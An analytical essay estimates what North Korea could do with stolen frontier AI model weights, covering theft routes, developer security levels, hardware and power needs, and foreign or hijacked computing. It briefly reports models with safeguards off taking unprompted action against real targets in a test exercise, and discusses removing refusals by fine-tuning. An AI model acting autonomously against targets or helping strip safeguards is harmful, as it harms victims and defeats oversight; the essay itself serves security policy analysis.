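# What North Korea could do with stolen frontier AI model weights

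## What stolen weights are and how North Korea might get them

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI systems at a given time. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI build two of the best-known families, Claude and GPT. Almost everything such a model can do depends on its weights, a very long list of numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable computers can run the model without its developer's consent.

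North Korea would have uses for such a copy. United Nations sanctions cut the country off from most legal trade, American AI companies do not serve it, and it earns foreign currency partly by stealing cryptocurrency and by placing programmers in foreign companies under false names. North Korea is not publicly known to have stolen frontier weights, so any account of what it could do with them is inferred from what is known about the models, the hackers and the developers' defences.

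### What a thief would hold

Training is the expensive part of making a model. A developer starts with random weights, feeds the model an enormous amount of text, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. A study of how to protect weights by the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models now.

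Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. The computer uses them to process the user's text and produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. RAND put the cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, so a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would cost less than $5. A thief would avoid the cost of training the model but would still have to pay to run it.

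The low price can mislead because it is a 2024 estimate and presumably reflects what inference costs a company with a full data centre. Frontier weights take up terabytes, and to run the model at a useful speed, an operator must hold the whole file in the fast memory of many linked accelerators, the chips (usually graphics processors) that do AI work. With too few accelerators, the model runs very slowly or not at all. For a country under export controls, having enough hardware matters more than the price per word. RAND thought the only other thing a thief would need was the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, and a capable engineer might infer that from the structure of the weights.

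Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, is far cheaper than the original run and can remove a model's trained refusal of dangerous requests. Other safeguards are not in the weights at all. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's own risk report. The two models differ in their classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. Fable 5, the public version, has broader classifiers, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Someone who copied the weights would not get the classifiers, and would in effect have Mythos 5.

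The thief would also escape supervision. A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, where the developer can watch what users do and shut them out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several state-linked and criminal operations that the company found and disrupted in this way between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's strongest. They had access to it for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took weights. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access to the model.

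A thief might even get an unreleased model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's August report describes an internal "Model 2" that staff use heavily for coding and research and that the company does not plan to release.

The stolen files would not include the training data or the methods North Korea would need to build a successor, and they would not improve when the developer improves its own version. The developer would also keep its chips and the engineers who know how to serve the model efficiently and fix it when it fails. North Korea would inherit the model's faults. According to rud.is, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026, on several models with safeguards off and internet access on, and in ten runs the models took unprompted action against real targets. Mythos 5 accounted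 for most of this action. An operator who removes the safeguards would risk the same kind of behaviour, which is a drawback for a state that wants its intrusions to stay hidden.

### Added value, and why it shrinks

Stolen weights matter only for what they allow beyond the alternatives, and North Korea has alternatives. It can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. It can also reach hosted models through false or stolen accounts. The useful quantity is therefore a difference:

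*added value = what the stolen model can do for a task − the most that an open-weight or hosted model can do for the same task*

Attackers can already do a lot with hosted models, without stealing the weights. Groups linked to North Korea, China, Iran and Russia have used advanced AI agents across the stages of a cyberattack, according to *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also notes that state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations. A suspected Russian espionage group used Claude to automate much of a campaign against more than 20 organisations before Anthropic disrupted it.

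Still, nearly all the misuse that Anthropic describes involved its weaker models. The one exception among the Fable and Mythos models was a case of illicit distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of another. Anthropic can only report what it detected, so this is weak evidence that nobody misused the strongest models. But it suggests that the added value of stolen weights would lie in using the strongest capabilities for tasks that a hosted model would refuse or its developer would notice.

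Open-weight models are a tougher comparison for stolen weights because they share the main attraction of a stolen copy, which is that nobody monitors private use. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that Chinese developers' embrace of such models is narrowing the gap between China and the United States. The remaining gap is hard to estimate. *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026), from the legal trade publication Data Protection Report, cited an estimate in May 2026 that capability equal to Mythos Preview would reach the wider market within 6 to 24 months, or between November 2026 and May 2028. The blogger at rud.is thought in August that this had already happened, and named GLM 5.3, a freely available Chinese model, as the equal of Mythos 5, but this is one practitioner's opinion and no benchmark supports it. It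 is reasonable to assume that stolen frontier weights would be some months ahead of open-weight models, while a two-year lead looks too long.

A stolen model loses its advantage as other models improve. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator thezvi, treats 1.5 points on the capability index that Anthropic uses as about one month of progress. Suppose that North Korea steals a model six months ahead of the best open-weight one, a lead of 9 points. If its engineers need two months to find computers and get the model working, and open-weight models advance at the same pace as the frontier, four months and 6 points of advantage remain. After those four months, North Korea could download an equally capable open-weight model.

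However, a single index can understate a model's lead. Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, equal to one month of progress, but it reached 62.8% against 50.3% on a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers. thezvi suspects that the index figure is too low. A stolen model could stay ahead on the few tasks its owner cares about after its general lead has gone. Its results would also remain useful after the model became outdated. North Korea would keep any money it stole during those four months, and could still use a weapons calculation that someone had checked. The ageing of the weights therefore matters most for uses that need the model for years, and least for a short campaign whose operators have prepared the targets and computers beforehand.

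How fast stolen weights lose their value also depends on what developers outside North Korea publish. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, the openly available alternative would stop improving, and a stolen American model would keep its value longer.

### The North Korean actors

The Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, controls most of the country's known hacking groups and now appears to have an AI unit. *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*, an analysis from 38 North, the Stimson Center's Korea programme, cites reporting on the Bureau's Research Center 227, one of several AI research units near the universities that train the country's hackers and programmers. If stolen weights ever reached Pyongyang, a unit like this would be a natural place to adapt them, although no public evidence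 shows that it has the computers to do so.

TraderTraitor is the US government's name for a group of North Korean hackers who steal cryptocurrency. The FBI blamed them for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. As far as is known, they hack for money, and targeting model weights would be new for them. But they have repeatedly broken into technology companies that had strong reasons to guard against them, and the same skills would help them steal weights.

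Kimsuky is an espionage group that collects political and military intelligence, especially on nuclear matters and policy towards the Korean peninsula. It specialises in posing as journalists, scholars and officials. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2023.

North Korea also places thousands of IT workers in remote programming jobs at foreign companies, under false names, and takes most of their pay. According to 38 North, most are there to earn money, but some are authorised to steal intellectual property, and some deliberately seek jobs at AI companies or in AI development. An investigator observed one worker who had won over a recruiter in Florida and obtained an interview with an AI-focused organisation. The worker copied the interview's live subtitles into a language model and read out its answers. On the same day, about 20 other companies showed interest in the same person for AI-related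 roles. The account is based on an unpublished internal analysis, and 38 North does not name the organisation, so the case shows that these workers seek AI jobs but is little evidence of whether they could succeed at a frontier developer.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed being "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. The disclosure was in its filing with the US securities regulator before its stock-market listing in November 2026. The quoted passage does not mention North Korea. Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence community to monitor its own staff, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

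Getting an operative hired at an AI developer under a false identity would not readily give North Korea a copy of the weights, because most employees who use a model don't need to read the full file. RAND thought this made weights easier to protect than other secrets. Many more people must know a model's architecture, and it is small enough for an engineer to remember. Such an operative would therefore more plausibly steal know-how than the weights. North Korea might still find the know-how useful, since a stolen weights file doesn't include it.

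North Korea need not steal the weights itself. A Chinese or Russian intelligence service or a criminal gang might steal them first and pass them on, or a leak might put them on the open internet. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing models from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. A public leak would give North Korea the model but no advantage over anyone else, because anyone could download the weights, as with an open-weight model.

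### How exposed the developers are

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level for each class. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching class and those below it.

| Security level | Attackers the developer can probably stop | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
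| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | About ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

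On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, 2026). The rating applies to the companies, not to particular models (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter on AI security, rates frontier companies slightly higher, broadly at level 3.

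Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the rating's precision, but Anthropic conceded the main point in its own August report. It said its protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the standard needed to stop those attackers. RAND's level 3 covers insiders, so excluding them is consistent with a rating just below that level. The insider exclusion is also the more worrying of the two in North Korea's case, given its IT workers.

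The people who spoke to the Financial Times were mainly thinking of China. Whether North Korea belongs in the same class has to be inferred, and its spending is a rough guide. RAND cites an allegation that the regime spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget on cyber operations, or around $400 million to $800 million. A $10 million operation, the size that level 4 security should withstand, would take between 1 and 3 percent of that. An operation at the top of the scale would cost more than the whole cyber budget. By this measure, North Korea can afford an attack that a level 3 developer would not reliably stop, but probably not the kind that only level 5 would stop. Money does not directly buy expertise, and RAND's classes also assume infrastructure and access that a state builds up over years. On the other hand, a state that has already paid for its tools spends much less on each new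 attack and can keep trying, whereas RAND's experts estimated the odds for a single attempt.

The incentive to steal weights is also growing. Developers are checking customers more strictly and making distillation harder. According to rud.is's summary of Anthropic's view, each legitimate route they close makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive. North Korea has to use hosted models under false names, so these restrictions would affect it early.

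Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that Rosen's list of better protections includes isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving employees less access, all of which could slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the government should require the companies to do more. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what mattered most. The top-ranked item was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Several of the report's writers disclose a conflict of interest because they work for firms that sell AI security, though those firms do not sell deterrence strategies. North Korea differs most from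 China in how it could be deterred. The United States already sanctions almost everything North Korea does abroad and has little more to take away, so a credible threat would have to come largely from the states that still trade with it and host its workers.

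## Computing power inside North Korea

If North Korea obtained a frontier model's weights, it would need a computer to run them on. A 2017 UN Security Council resolution bars every country from selling North Korea machinery or electrical equipment, including computers. The country's published AI research seems to rely on graphics cards about eight years old. Whether such hardware could run a stolen model depends on the model's size and how much work the operator wants it to do.

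### Memory and speed

Frontier developers do not publish the sizes of their models, so an estimate has to start from an open-weight one. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. It is a convenient stand-in because its size is public and round. A stolen model could well be larger, and one with twice the parameters would need twice the memory:

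*memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory*

At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 GB. The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing, and this grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre accelerator that went on sale in 2024, has 141 GB of fast memory. A server usually has eight of them, for a total of 1,128 GB, which leaves 128 GB for working memory after the weights are loaded.

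A gaming card from 2018 typically has 8 GB of memory. An operator would need 125 such cards just to hold the weights and about 140 to match the server's working memory. An ordinary desktop computer takes a few cards at most, so the operator would have to link 30 or more computers.

Engineers can halve these numbers by rounding each parameter to 4 bits. The weights then take up 500 GB, which fits on four H200s or 63 gaming cards. The rounding usually reduces accuracy only slightly, and Moonshot released a later version of Kimi K2 mostly in 4-bit form.

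Memory determines whether the model runs at all. Its speed depends mainly on how fast the chips can read that memory, because a model has to read the parameters it uses again for every token it writes. For a single user, the reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives a rough upper limit:

*tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token*

An H200 can read 4.8 terabytes of memory per second, so eight can read 38.4. A trillion-parameter model that used every parameter for every token would have to read 1 terabyte per token, which would limit it to 38 tokens, or about 29 words, per second. Kimi K2 reads much less because it is a mixture-of-experts model, with its parameters divided into many blocks, and it uses only a few blocks for each token, about 32 billion parameters in all. This raises the limit to 1,200 tokens per second, but real systems are far slower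 because the chips also have to exchange results and read the working memory.

This design helps an operator with poor hardware because it reduces the bandwidth the model needs, though not the memory. The table applies the formula to three ways of holding the model at 8 bits per weight.

| Hardware | Bandwidth for one user | Limit if the model reads every parameter | Limit if it reads 32 billion |
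|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s | 38,400 GB/s | 38 tokens/s | 1,200 tokens/s |
| 125 gaming cards from 2018, working in turn | 448 GB/s | 0.4 tokens/s | 14 tokens/s |
| An older server with over 1,000 GB of ordinary memory and no accelerator | about 200 GB/s | 0.2 tokens/s | 6 tokens/s |

The gaming cards perform badly because the simplest arrangement gives each card a slice of the model and passes every token through the slices in order, so only one card reads its slice at a time. The server in the last row, a large machine of the kind companies buy for databases, could run a model like Kimi K2 at 6 tokens per second, about as fast as most people read. Even a country without modern accelerators could therefore run a frontier model.

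At about six tokens per second, North Korea could get very little work out of a stolen model. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and 10,000 tokens would take 28 minutes. An agent (a program in which a model plans and carries out a long task by itself) writing two million tokens would need almost four days. These times are best cases, and they assume a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token. A frontier model may use several times as many.

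### Three scales of use

One modern server is the smallest installation that would be useful for serious work. It can serve many users at once, because a chip that has read a parameter from memory can apply it to several conversations before reading the next. Suppose that 50 people or agents share the eight-H200 server and that their combined requests use every parameter. The server reads all 1,000 GB for each round of tokens and completes 38 rounds per second, so each user gets 38 tokens per second and the total is 1,900 per second, or about 160 million per day. A real server might manage half of that, and long documents would fill the working memory before 50 users had joined. Even so, it could support a team of analysts or programmers, or a few dozen agents.

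The server uses a modest amount of electricity. Digital Today, a South Korean technology outlet, gives the H200's rating as up to 700 watts, so eight of them draw up to 5.6 kilowatts. The processors, fans and network equipment bring the server to about 10 kilowatts, and cooling might bring the total to 13, which a small diesel generator can supply. The 125 gaming cards would draw up to 22 kilowatts at full load and do far less computing.

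A team with one or two servers could also modify the model. Engineers often do this by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. With the weights stored at 4 bits each, one server would have more than 600 GB free for this, so removing a stolen model's refusals would take little more hardware than running it. Fine-tuning all the weights would take 15 servers, because the computer also has to store the intermediate results of training, which brings the total to roughly 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 GB.

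At the next scale up, 300 servers could run 15,000 agents, at 50 per server. Each server would hold a complete copy of the model, so the servers would not need fast connections to one another. With cooling, they would draw about 4 megawatts. Money would be a smaller obstacle than getting the hardware. If a smuggled server cost $400,000, 300 would cost $120 million, about 8 percent of what the FBI says North Korea stole from Bybit in one day. But North Korea would have to get 2,400 modern accelerators past export controls, in servers weighing about 130 kg each and almost 40 tonnes in total. The machines would also need spare parts and technicians who know them. An operation that wanted thousands of agents would find it easier to rent or hijack computers abroad.

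Training a successor is the largest of the three. A standard estimate of the arithmetic is:

*training operations = 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens*

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. An H200 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best and perhaps 40 percent of that during training. One server would need almost 30 years to repeat the run, while 300 servers could in theory do it in five weeks. But Kimi K2 is a 2025 model, and North Korea could download it instead. If a successor to a current frontier model took 10²⁶ operations, a round number assumed for illustration, training it in three months would require about 4,000 servers, or 32,000 accelerators. The accelerators would need very fast links because they would all be working on the same model. The estimate excludes the failed experiments that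 come before a successful run.

South Korea had roughly 65,000 AI graphics processors before a deal with Nvidia that raises the number above 300,000, according to Kim's *South Korea's 260,000 GPUs and vision for AI hub*. North Korea would need half as many processors as South Korea had before the deal for one training run.

### The chips North Korean researchers use

Outsiders know North Korea's AI hardware mainly from what its researchers publish. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, an early overview from January 2024, traces the country's AI work to the 1990s, when scientists began using neural networks for tasks such as forecasting air pollution. The government founded an AI research institute in 2013. Kim Il Sung University, the country's most prestigious, opened a centre for speech recognition, text recognition and data analysis the following year, and many universities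 added AI programmes from 2018. In 2020 a North Korean company launched two phones that it claimed used deep neural networks to recognise faces, voices and fingerprints. The overview includes little about chips, except that sanctions may hinder attempts to buy them.

MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025) summarises a November 2025 report by the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a think tank attached to South Korea's intelligence service. The report describes "lightweight algorithms" that North Korean researchers had developed for recognising faces, tracking several moving objects, synthesising speech and analysing accents in settings with little power and little data. According to Parameter's *North Korea Uses NVIDIA GPUs to Advance AI Research*, a secondary account of the same report, North Korea had not deployed cutting-edge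 models.

The Shib Daily's *North Korea Uses Banned Nvidia GPUs to Supercharge Crypto Theft Efforts* names a specific chip, Nvidia's "GeForce RTX 2700", but Nvidia has never sold a card with that name. Most likely, someone swapped two digits of RTX 2070, a gaming card from October 2018 with 8 GB of memory, though this still needs to be checked against the Korean original. The word "banned", which is also in the headline of Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto*, makes the card sound more powerful than it is. Shops in most countries sold the RTX 2070 to ordinary consumers, and it is banned for North Korea because nearly all electronics are.

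A second INSS report, from June 2026, is consistent with the 2018 date. The Human Rights Foundation (HRF) summarised it in a newsletter on AI and repression. INSS found rapid progress and concluded that North Korea had probably achieved working face recognition, speech synthesis, voice analysis and visual tracking, using hardware that mostly dated from 2016 to 2018 or had been smuggled in second-hand. HRF calls the results alarming, and they may be for surveillance. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because a face-recognition network can be thousands of times smaller than Kimi K2.

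The main weakness of this evidence is that INSS based its June conclusions on publications from North Korean universities. A military unit that had smuggled in modern accelerators would have no reason to mention them in a journal. The reports are therefore a poor guide to what the Reconnaissance General Bureau's Research Center 227 might have, even though they are fairly reliable on what university researchers use. The smuggled second-hand chips show that a supply route exists. But if the state had plenty of modern accelerators, some would probably have reached its best universities, and their papers would start to describe larger models.

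Yoon (2025), *North Korea's National Cyber–AI Strategy under Kim Jong-un*, by a researcher at a South Korean state institute, lists 19 articles on computing from the first 2025 issues of three North Korean journals. They cover subjects such as Korean speech recognition, fine-dust forecasts and finding arteries in heart scans. None of the titles mentions a large language model. The articles use international methods, including YOLO, which finds objects in images, and LSTM, an older kind of network for text and other sequences. One article builds a question-answering system on a variant of LSTM. By about 2020, most researchers elsewhere had abandoned LSTM for that purpose in favour of transformers, the design behind today's language models. The articles are only one or two pages long, and Yoon warns that secret military work may be at a different level.

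North Korea's AI ambitions go beyond these papers. In June 2025 Kim Il Sung University's AI institute announced "a high goal of using GPT technology" to replace even intellectual labour, according to Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Ventures into AI*. Yoon's budget figures show planned spending on science and technology growing by 9.5 percent in 2024 and 9.0 percent in 2025, while the whole budget grew by 3.4 and 3.8 percent. North Korea publishes only growth rates, however, so outsiders can't tell how much of this money goes to AI or chips.

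### Electricity and skilled staff

Yoon's list of structural limits on North Korean AI includes a chronic power shortage, old hardware, and a lack of data caused by the closed national network. The Korea Development Institute's November 2026 economic review (KDI, 2026) includes a satellite study of the North's main hydropower plants and the limits on their operation. Because the North depends on rivers for electricity, its supply also varies by season.

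The electricity shortage matters much less for running a model than for training one, and it is unlikely to prevent small-scale use of a stolen model. South Korean official estimates in recent years have put the North's annual generation at roughly 25 terawatt-hours, an average of about 2.9 gigawatts. One server with its cooling would use a negligible share of that, and 300 would use about 0.14 percent. The 4,000 servers for a training run would draw over 50 megawatts, just under 2 percent of national output, continuously for three months. The state puts weapons ahead of household lighting and could find that much power, but it would have to take it from factories or cities, and a power cut would stop the whole run. After a power cut, a single server needs only a few minutes to reload the weights, and batteries or a generator can prevent the interruption.

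North Korea probably has enough skilled people to run a stolen model. In NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, from mid-2024, a programmer who had defected from the North said that the country had the talent but was held back by a lack of contact with foreign researchers, internet access and high-performance hardware. Its remote IT workers are further evidence of talent. *How North Korea turned its tech talent into a global money-making machine* (Kim and Reddy, 2026), which draws on the experiences of former workers, reports that their colleagues have got into some of the world's largest companies. Serving a trillion-parameter model takes different skills from writing software for an employer, but one server needs only a handful of specialists, and free software handles most of the work for models with a published design.

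A stolen model would be harder to run, because the engineers would first have to work out its secret design and then write some of the serving software themselves. They would also have little outside help. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) points out that a UN resolution of November 2016 prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea, and Yoon cites an estimate that fewer than 100,000 North Koreans can use the global internet. Neither barrier is complete. The earlier 38 North survey found that Ri Jonghyok, a machine-learning researcher at Kim Il Sung University, had published with Chinese scientists between 2018 and 2020. In 2023 Ri published a paper on transfer learning, which means adapting a trained model to a new task with little extra data or computing. Fine-tuning a stolen model would take the same general skill,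 though at a vastly larger scale. The hacking group Kimsuky has already set up tools for running language models on its own machines, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026).

### Small models, and a few smuggled servers

This evidence suggests that old chips are good enough for small language models. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB at 4 bits, so it fits on a single RTX 2070 with room for working memory, and by the speed formula it could generate at most 112 tokens per second. Such a model can translate, summarise documents and write plausible emails. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, NK News' *How North Korea could leverage China’s DeepSeek AI model* presented R1 as an economical way for North Korea to get its own model. This is right about the small versions that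 DeepSeek released alongside R1, but the full R1 has 671 billion parameters and would need 84 of the old gaming cards to hold them at 8 bits, plus more for working memory.

The small-model argument also gives little reason to think stolen weights would be valuable, because the abilities that make a frontier model worth stealing need the large memory.

Distillation could partly get around this, since North Korea would need suitable hardware only while the stolen model wrote training examples for a small one. DeepSeek made its small versions of R1 with about 800,000 examples. If each example had 5,000 tokens, they would total 4 billion tokens, which a server with eight H200s could write in about 50 days at half its theoretical speed. The small model could then run on old cards. It would copy the stolen model best on the narrow tasks in the examples and would lose much of the ability to handle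 long or unfamiliar problems. An open-weight model could also write the examples, which limits the gain from theft.

Old chips rule out uses of a frontier model that need speed or many agents, but North Korea would need only a few modern servers to overcome that limit. Four servers of eight H200s each would cost perhaps $1.6 million, fit in one truck and draw about 50 kilowatts with cooling, too little to stand out in a satellite image. They could support up to 200 simultaneous users or agents, or run three copies of the model while the fourth machine supplied spare parts. That would be plenty for searching stolen documents or looking for flaws in software, where the quality of each answer matters more than the number of answers. If smugglers can already bring in second-hand chips, they could plausibly bring in a handful of servers, although no public evidence shows that North Korea has obtained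 any this way. Hundreds of servers inside the country look unlikely, and a cluster able to train a frontier-level successor to the stolen model looks out of reach.

Those four servers could run a free model just as well. HRF describes GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from mid-2026, as performing very close to the best American models. Smuggled servers would therefore be useful to North Korea even without a theft, which gives it a reason to acquire them before stealing anything. It could also practise on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K2, which would help it put a stolen frontier model to use sooner. The clearest public sign that North Korea could host a stolen model would be a North Korean paper or hacking tool built on a full-size open-weight model running inside the country.

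## Running a stolen model on computers abroad

An operation with thousands of agents would need hundreds of servers, which are easier to find in foreign data centres than to smuggle into North Korea. Renting also makes sense because stolen weights are useful only briefly. Suppose a cloud company charges $3 an hour for an H200, a round figure for illustration. A server with eight of them would cost $24 an hour, and renting 300 servers for the four months in which a stolen model might stay ahead of free ones would cost about $21 million. Buying the same servers at the smuggler's price assumed earlier would cost $120 million, and the model would age while they were in transit.

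Operators in Pyongyang could direct a large foreign cluster over a low-bandwidth connection, because text takes up so little space. Even at their theoretical peak, 300 servers would generate about 570,000 tokens, or 2.3 megabytes, per second, which a home broadband line can carry. The weights would never have to enter the country.

### Operations that already run from other countries

North Korea is not publicly known to have run a large AI model abroad, but it already does much of its other computer work there. The fullest account of that work comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), a group of 11 countries that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea. The countries set it up in October 2024, after a Russian veto ended the United Nations' panel of experts that April, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

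MSMT's *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) estimates that in early 2025 North Korea had 1,000 to 1,500 IT workers in China, 150 to 300 in Russia, and 450 to 1,200 at home. Laos and several African countries hosted a few dozen more. Russia could have received another 350 to 1,800 during 2025, many of them on student visas. IT workers are a small part of North Korea's workforce abroad. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) puts the number of North Korean labourers at 20,000 to 70,000 in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia.

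Much of this rests on intelligence that the member governments have not published, and neither China nor Russia belongs to the group. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) praises the detail but objects that MSMT blurs the line between IT workers and hackers. The distinction matters here because someone who can write software in Shenyang can't necessarily run a secret computing operation there. The probable IT workers who stole $62.5 million from the online game Munchables in 2024 managed to cash out only about $6,000 and gave the money back.

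*Russian Infrastructure Plays Crucial Role in North Korean Cybercrime Operations*, published by the security company Trend Micro in April 2025, traces hacking campaigns to five ranges of Russian internet addresses. Most of them belong to organisations in Khabarovsk and in Khasan, a town one mile from the North Korean border. North Korea has only 1,024 internet addresses of its own. Operators used the Russian addresses to control dozens of rented servers around the world, and at least once they sent traffic through a hijacked cloud machine. They also used a server in Russia to crack the passwords of cryptocurrency wallets. The password cracking is the closest known precedent for running a model abroad because it takes a lot of computation, while the other servers mainly hid the operators' location. Trend Micro has only low to medium confidence that any Russian organisation knowingly shared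 its infrastructure.

The UN panel's last full report, from March 2024, is harder to interpret. Meduza's *North Korean hackers linked to Russia suspected in Binance crypto exchange hack* (2026) quotes it as saying that Lazarus, a loose name for several North Korean hacking groups, is "very active in the Russian Federation" and still has access to Russian systems. This could mean that Lazarus works from Russia or that it hacks Russians. The second reading is plausible because MSMT describes another North Korean group, Konni, that has spied mainly on Russian officials and related targets since at least 2012.

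### Four sources of foreign computing power

North Korea could rent cloud machines through a front company or a person with no known ties to the country. Commercial clouds offer advanced accelerators, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, as 38 North noted in January 2024. Somebody abroad would have to lend the identity, and the provider would have to not notice who the real customer was. North Korean IT workers already have such helpers. Some workers use bank accounts in the names of Chinese citizens, and a team in Laos worked through computers that Ukrainians had made available in Ukraine. The Insider's *U.S. sanctions two Russian nationals for helping North Korea exchange cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned two Russians and eight North Koreans over IT-worker schemes.

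A North Korean front company renting a handful of servers would look like any small software company. Renting three hundred would cost about $5 million a month, and providers usually negotiate contracts of that size with people they have met. The provider would want to know what the customer does, and a front company with no products or staff would have trouble answering. If the provider learned that the customer was a front for North Korea, it could cut off access within minutes, and its government could order it to.

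**Owned servers.** A North Korean front company in China or Russia could also buy servers and install them there. It would need a seller and a building with enough power, and the local police would have to tolerate the operation or fail to notice it. Some fronts already buy hardware. Ryugyong, an IT company under North Korea's Munitions Industry Department, tried to obtain drone parts in or through China, according to MSMT. The building would limit the number of servers. Another company, Kyonghung, houses its 15 people in the dormitory of a clothing factory near Dandong. A factory could power several servers, but 300 would need an industrial site whose owner and electricity supplier would notice the load.

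China has far more accelerators than Russia, which has been under Western chip controls since 2022 and whose own companies compete for smuggled chips. But Russia has been the more welcoming host in recent years, so it would probably supervise North Koreans less closely. North Korean officials in either country could look after an installation. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *North Korea steps up on several fronts* names Beijing, Dalian, Shenyang, Moscow and Blagoveshchensk, on Russia's border with China, as the centres of North Korean intelligence activity in the two countries.

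Scientific ties could give North Korea access to computers at a foreign university or research institute. 38 North counted 161 papers from 2017 to 2023 that had North Korean authors and might involve AI. About 70 had Chinese co-authors, and 45 foreign universities and institutes took part overall. Several of the most active were in north-eastern China, including Northeastern University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. One North Korean author had earned a doctorate at Northeastern, and Chinese state research grants paid for one of the joint papers. The count overstates cooperation on AI because the search terms also picked up papers on ordinary statistics. Some projects may also have begun before the UN banned scientific cooperation with North Korea in November 2016.

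A sympathetic professor could probably share a few servers for a project that looked like normal research. Users of a university cluster usually wait in a queue, and administrators can see which jobs are running. Using hundreds of servers would require approval from a large laboratory or a defence institute, which would make the host government a partner in the operation. The Estonian service reports that North Korea wants to send students to Russian universities to study nuclear and other high-technology fields, which could create more opportunities for this kind of access in Russia.

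**Hijacking.** North Korea could run the model on other people's computers without their consent, as long as they did not notice. Its hackers have the skill to break in. In the Bybit theft, they got into the Amazon cloud account of Safe{Wallet}, the company whose software Bybit used to approve transfers. They used the account to alter a web page, which is quick and cheap. Running a stolen model would add almost $600 a day to the victim's bill for one server, and more than $170,000 a day for 300, so the victim would probably find out within days or weeks.

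Hijacked home computers are a poor substitute. If a trillion-parameter model were split across 125 machines with 8 GB gaming cards, producing each token would require sending data through all of them in turn over the internet. At 30 milliseconds per step, one token would take almost four seconds, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than ten hours.

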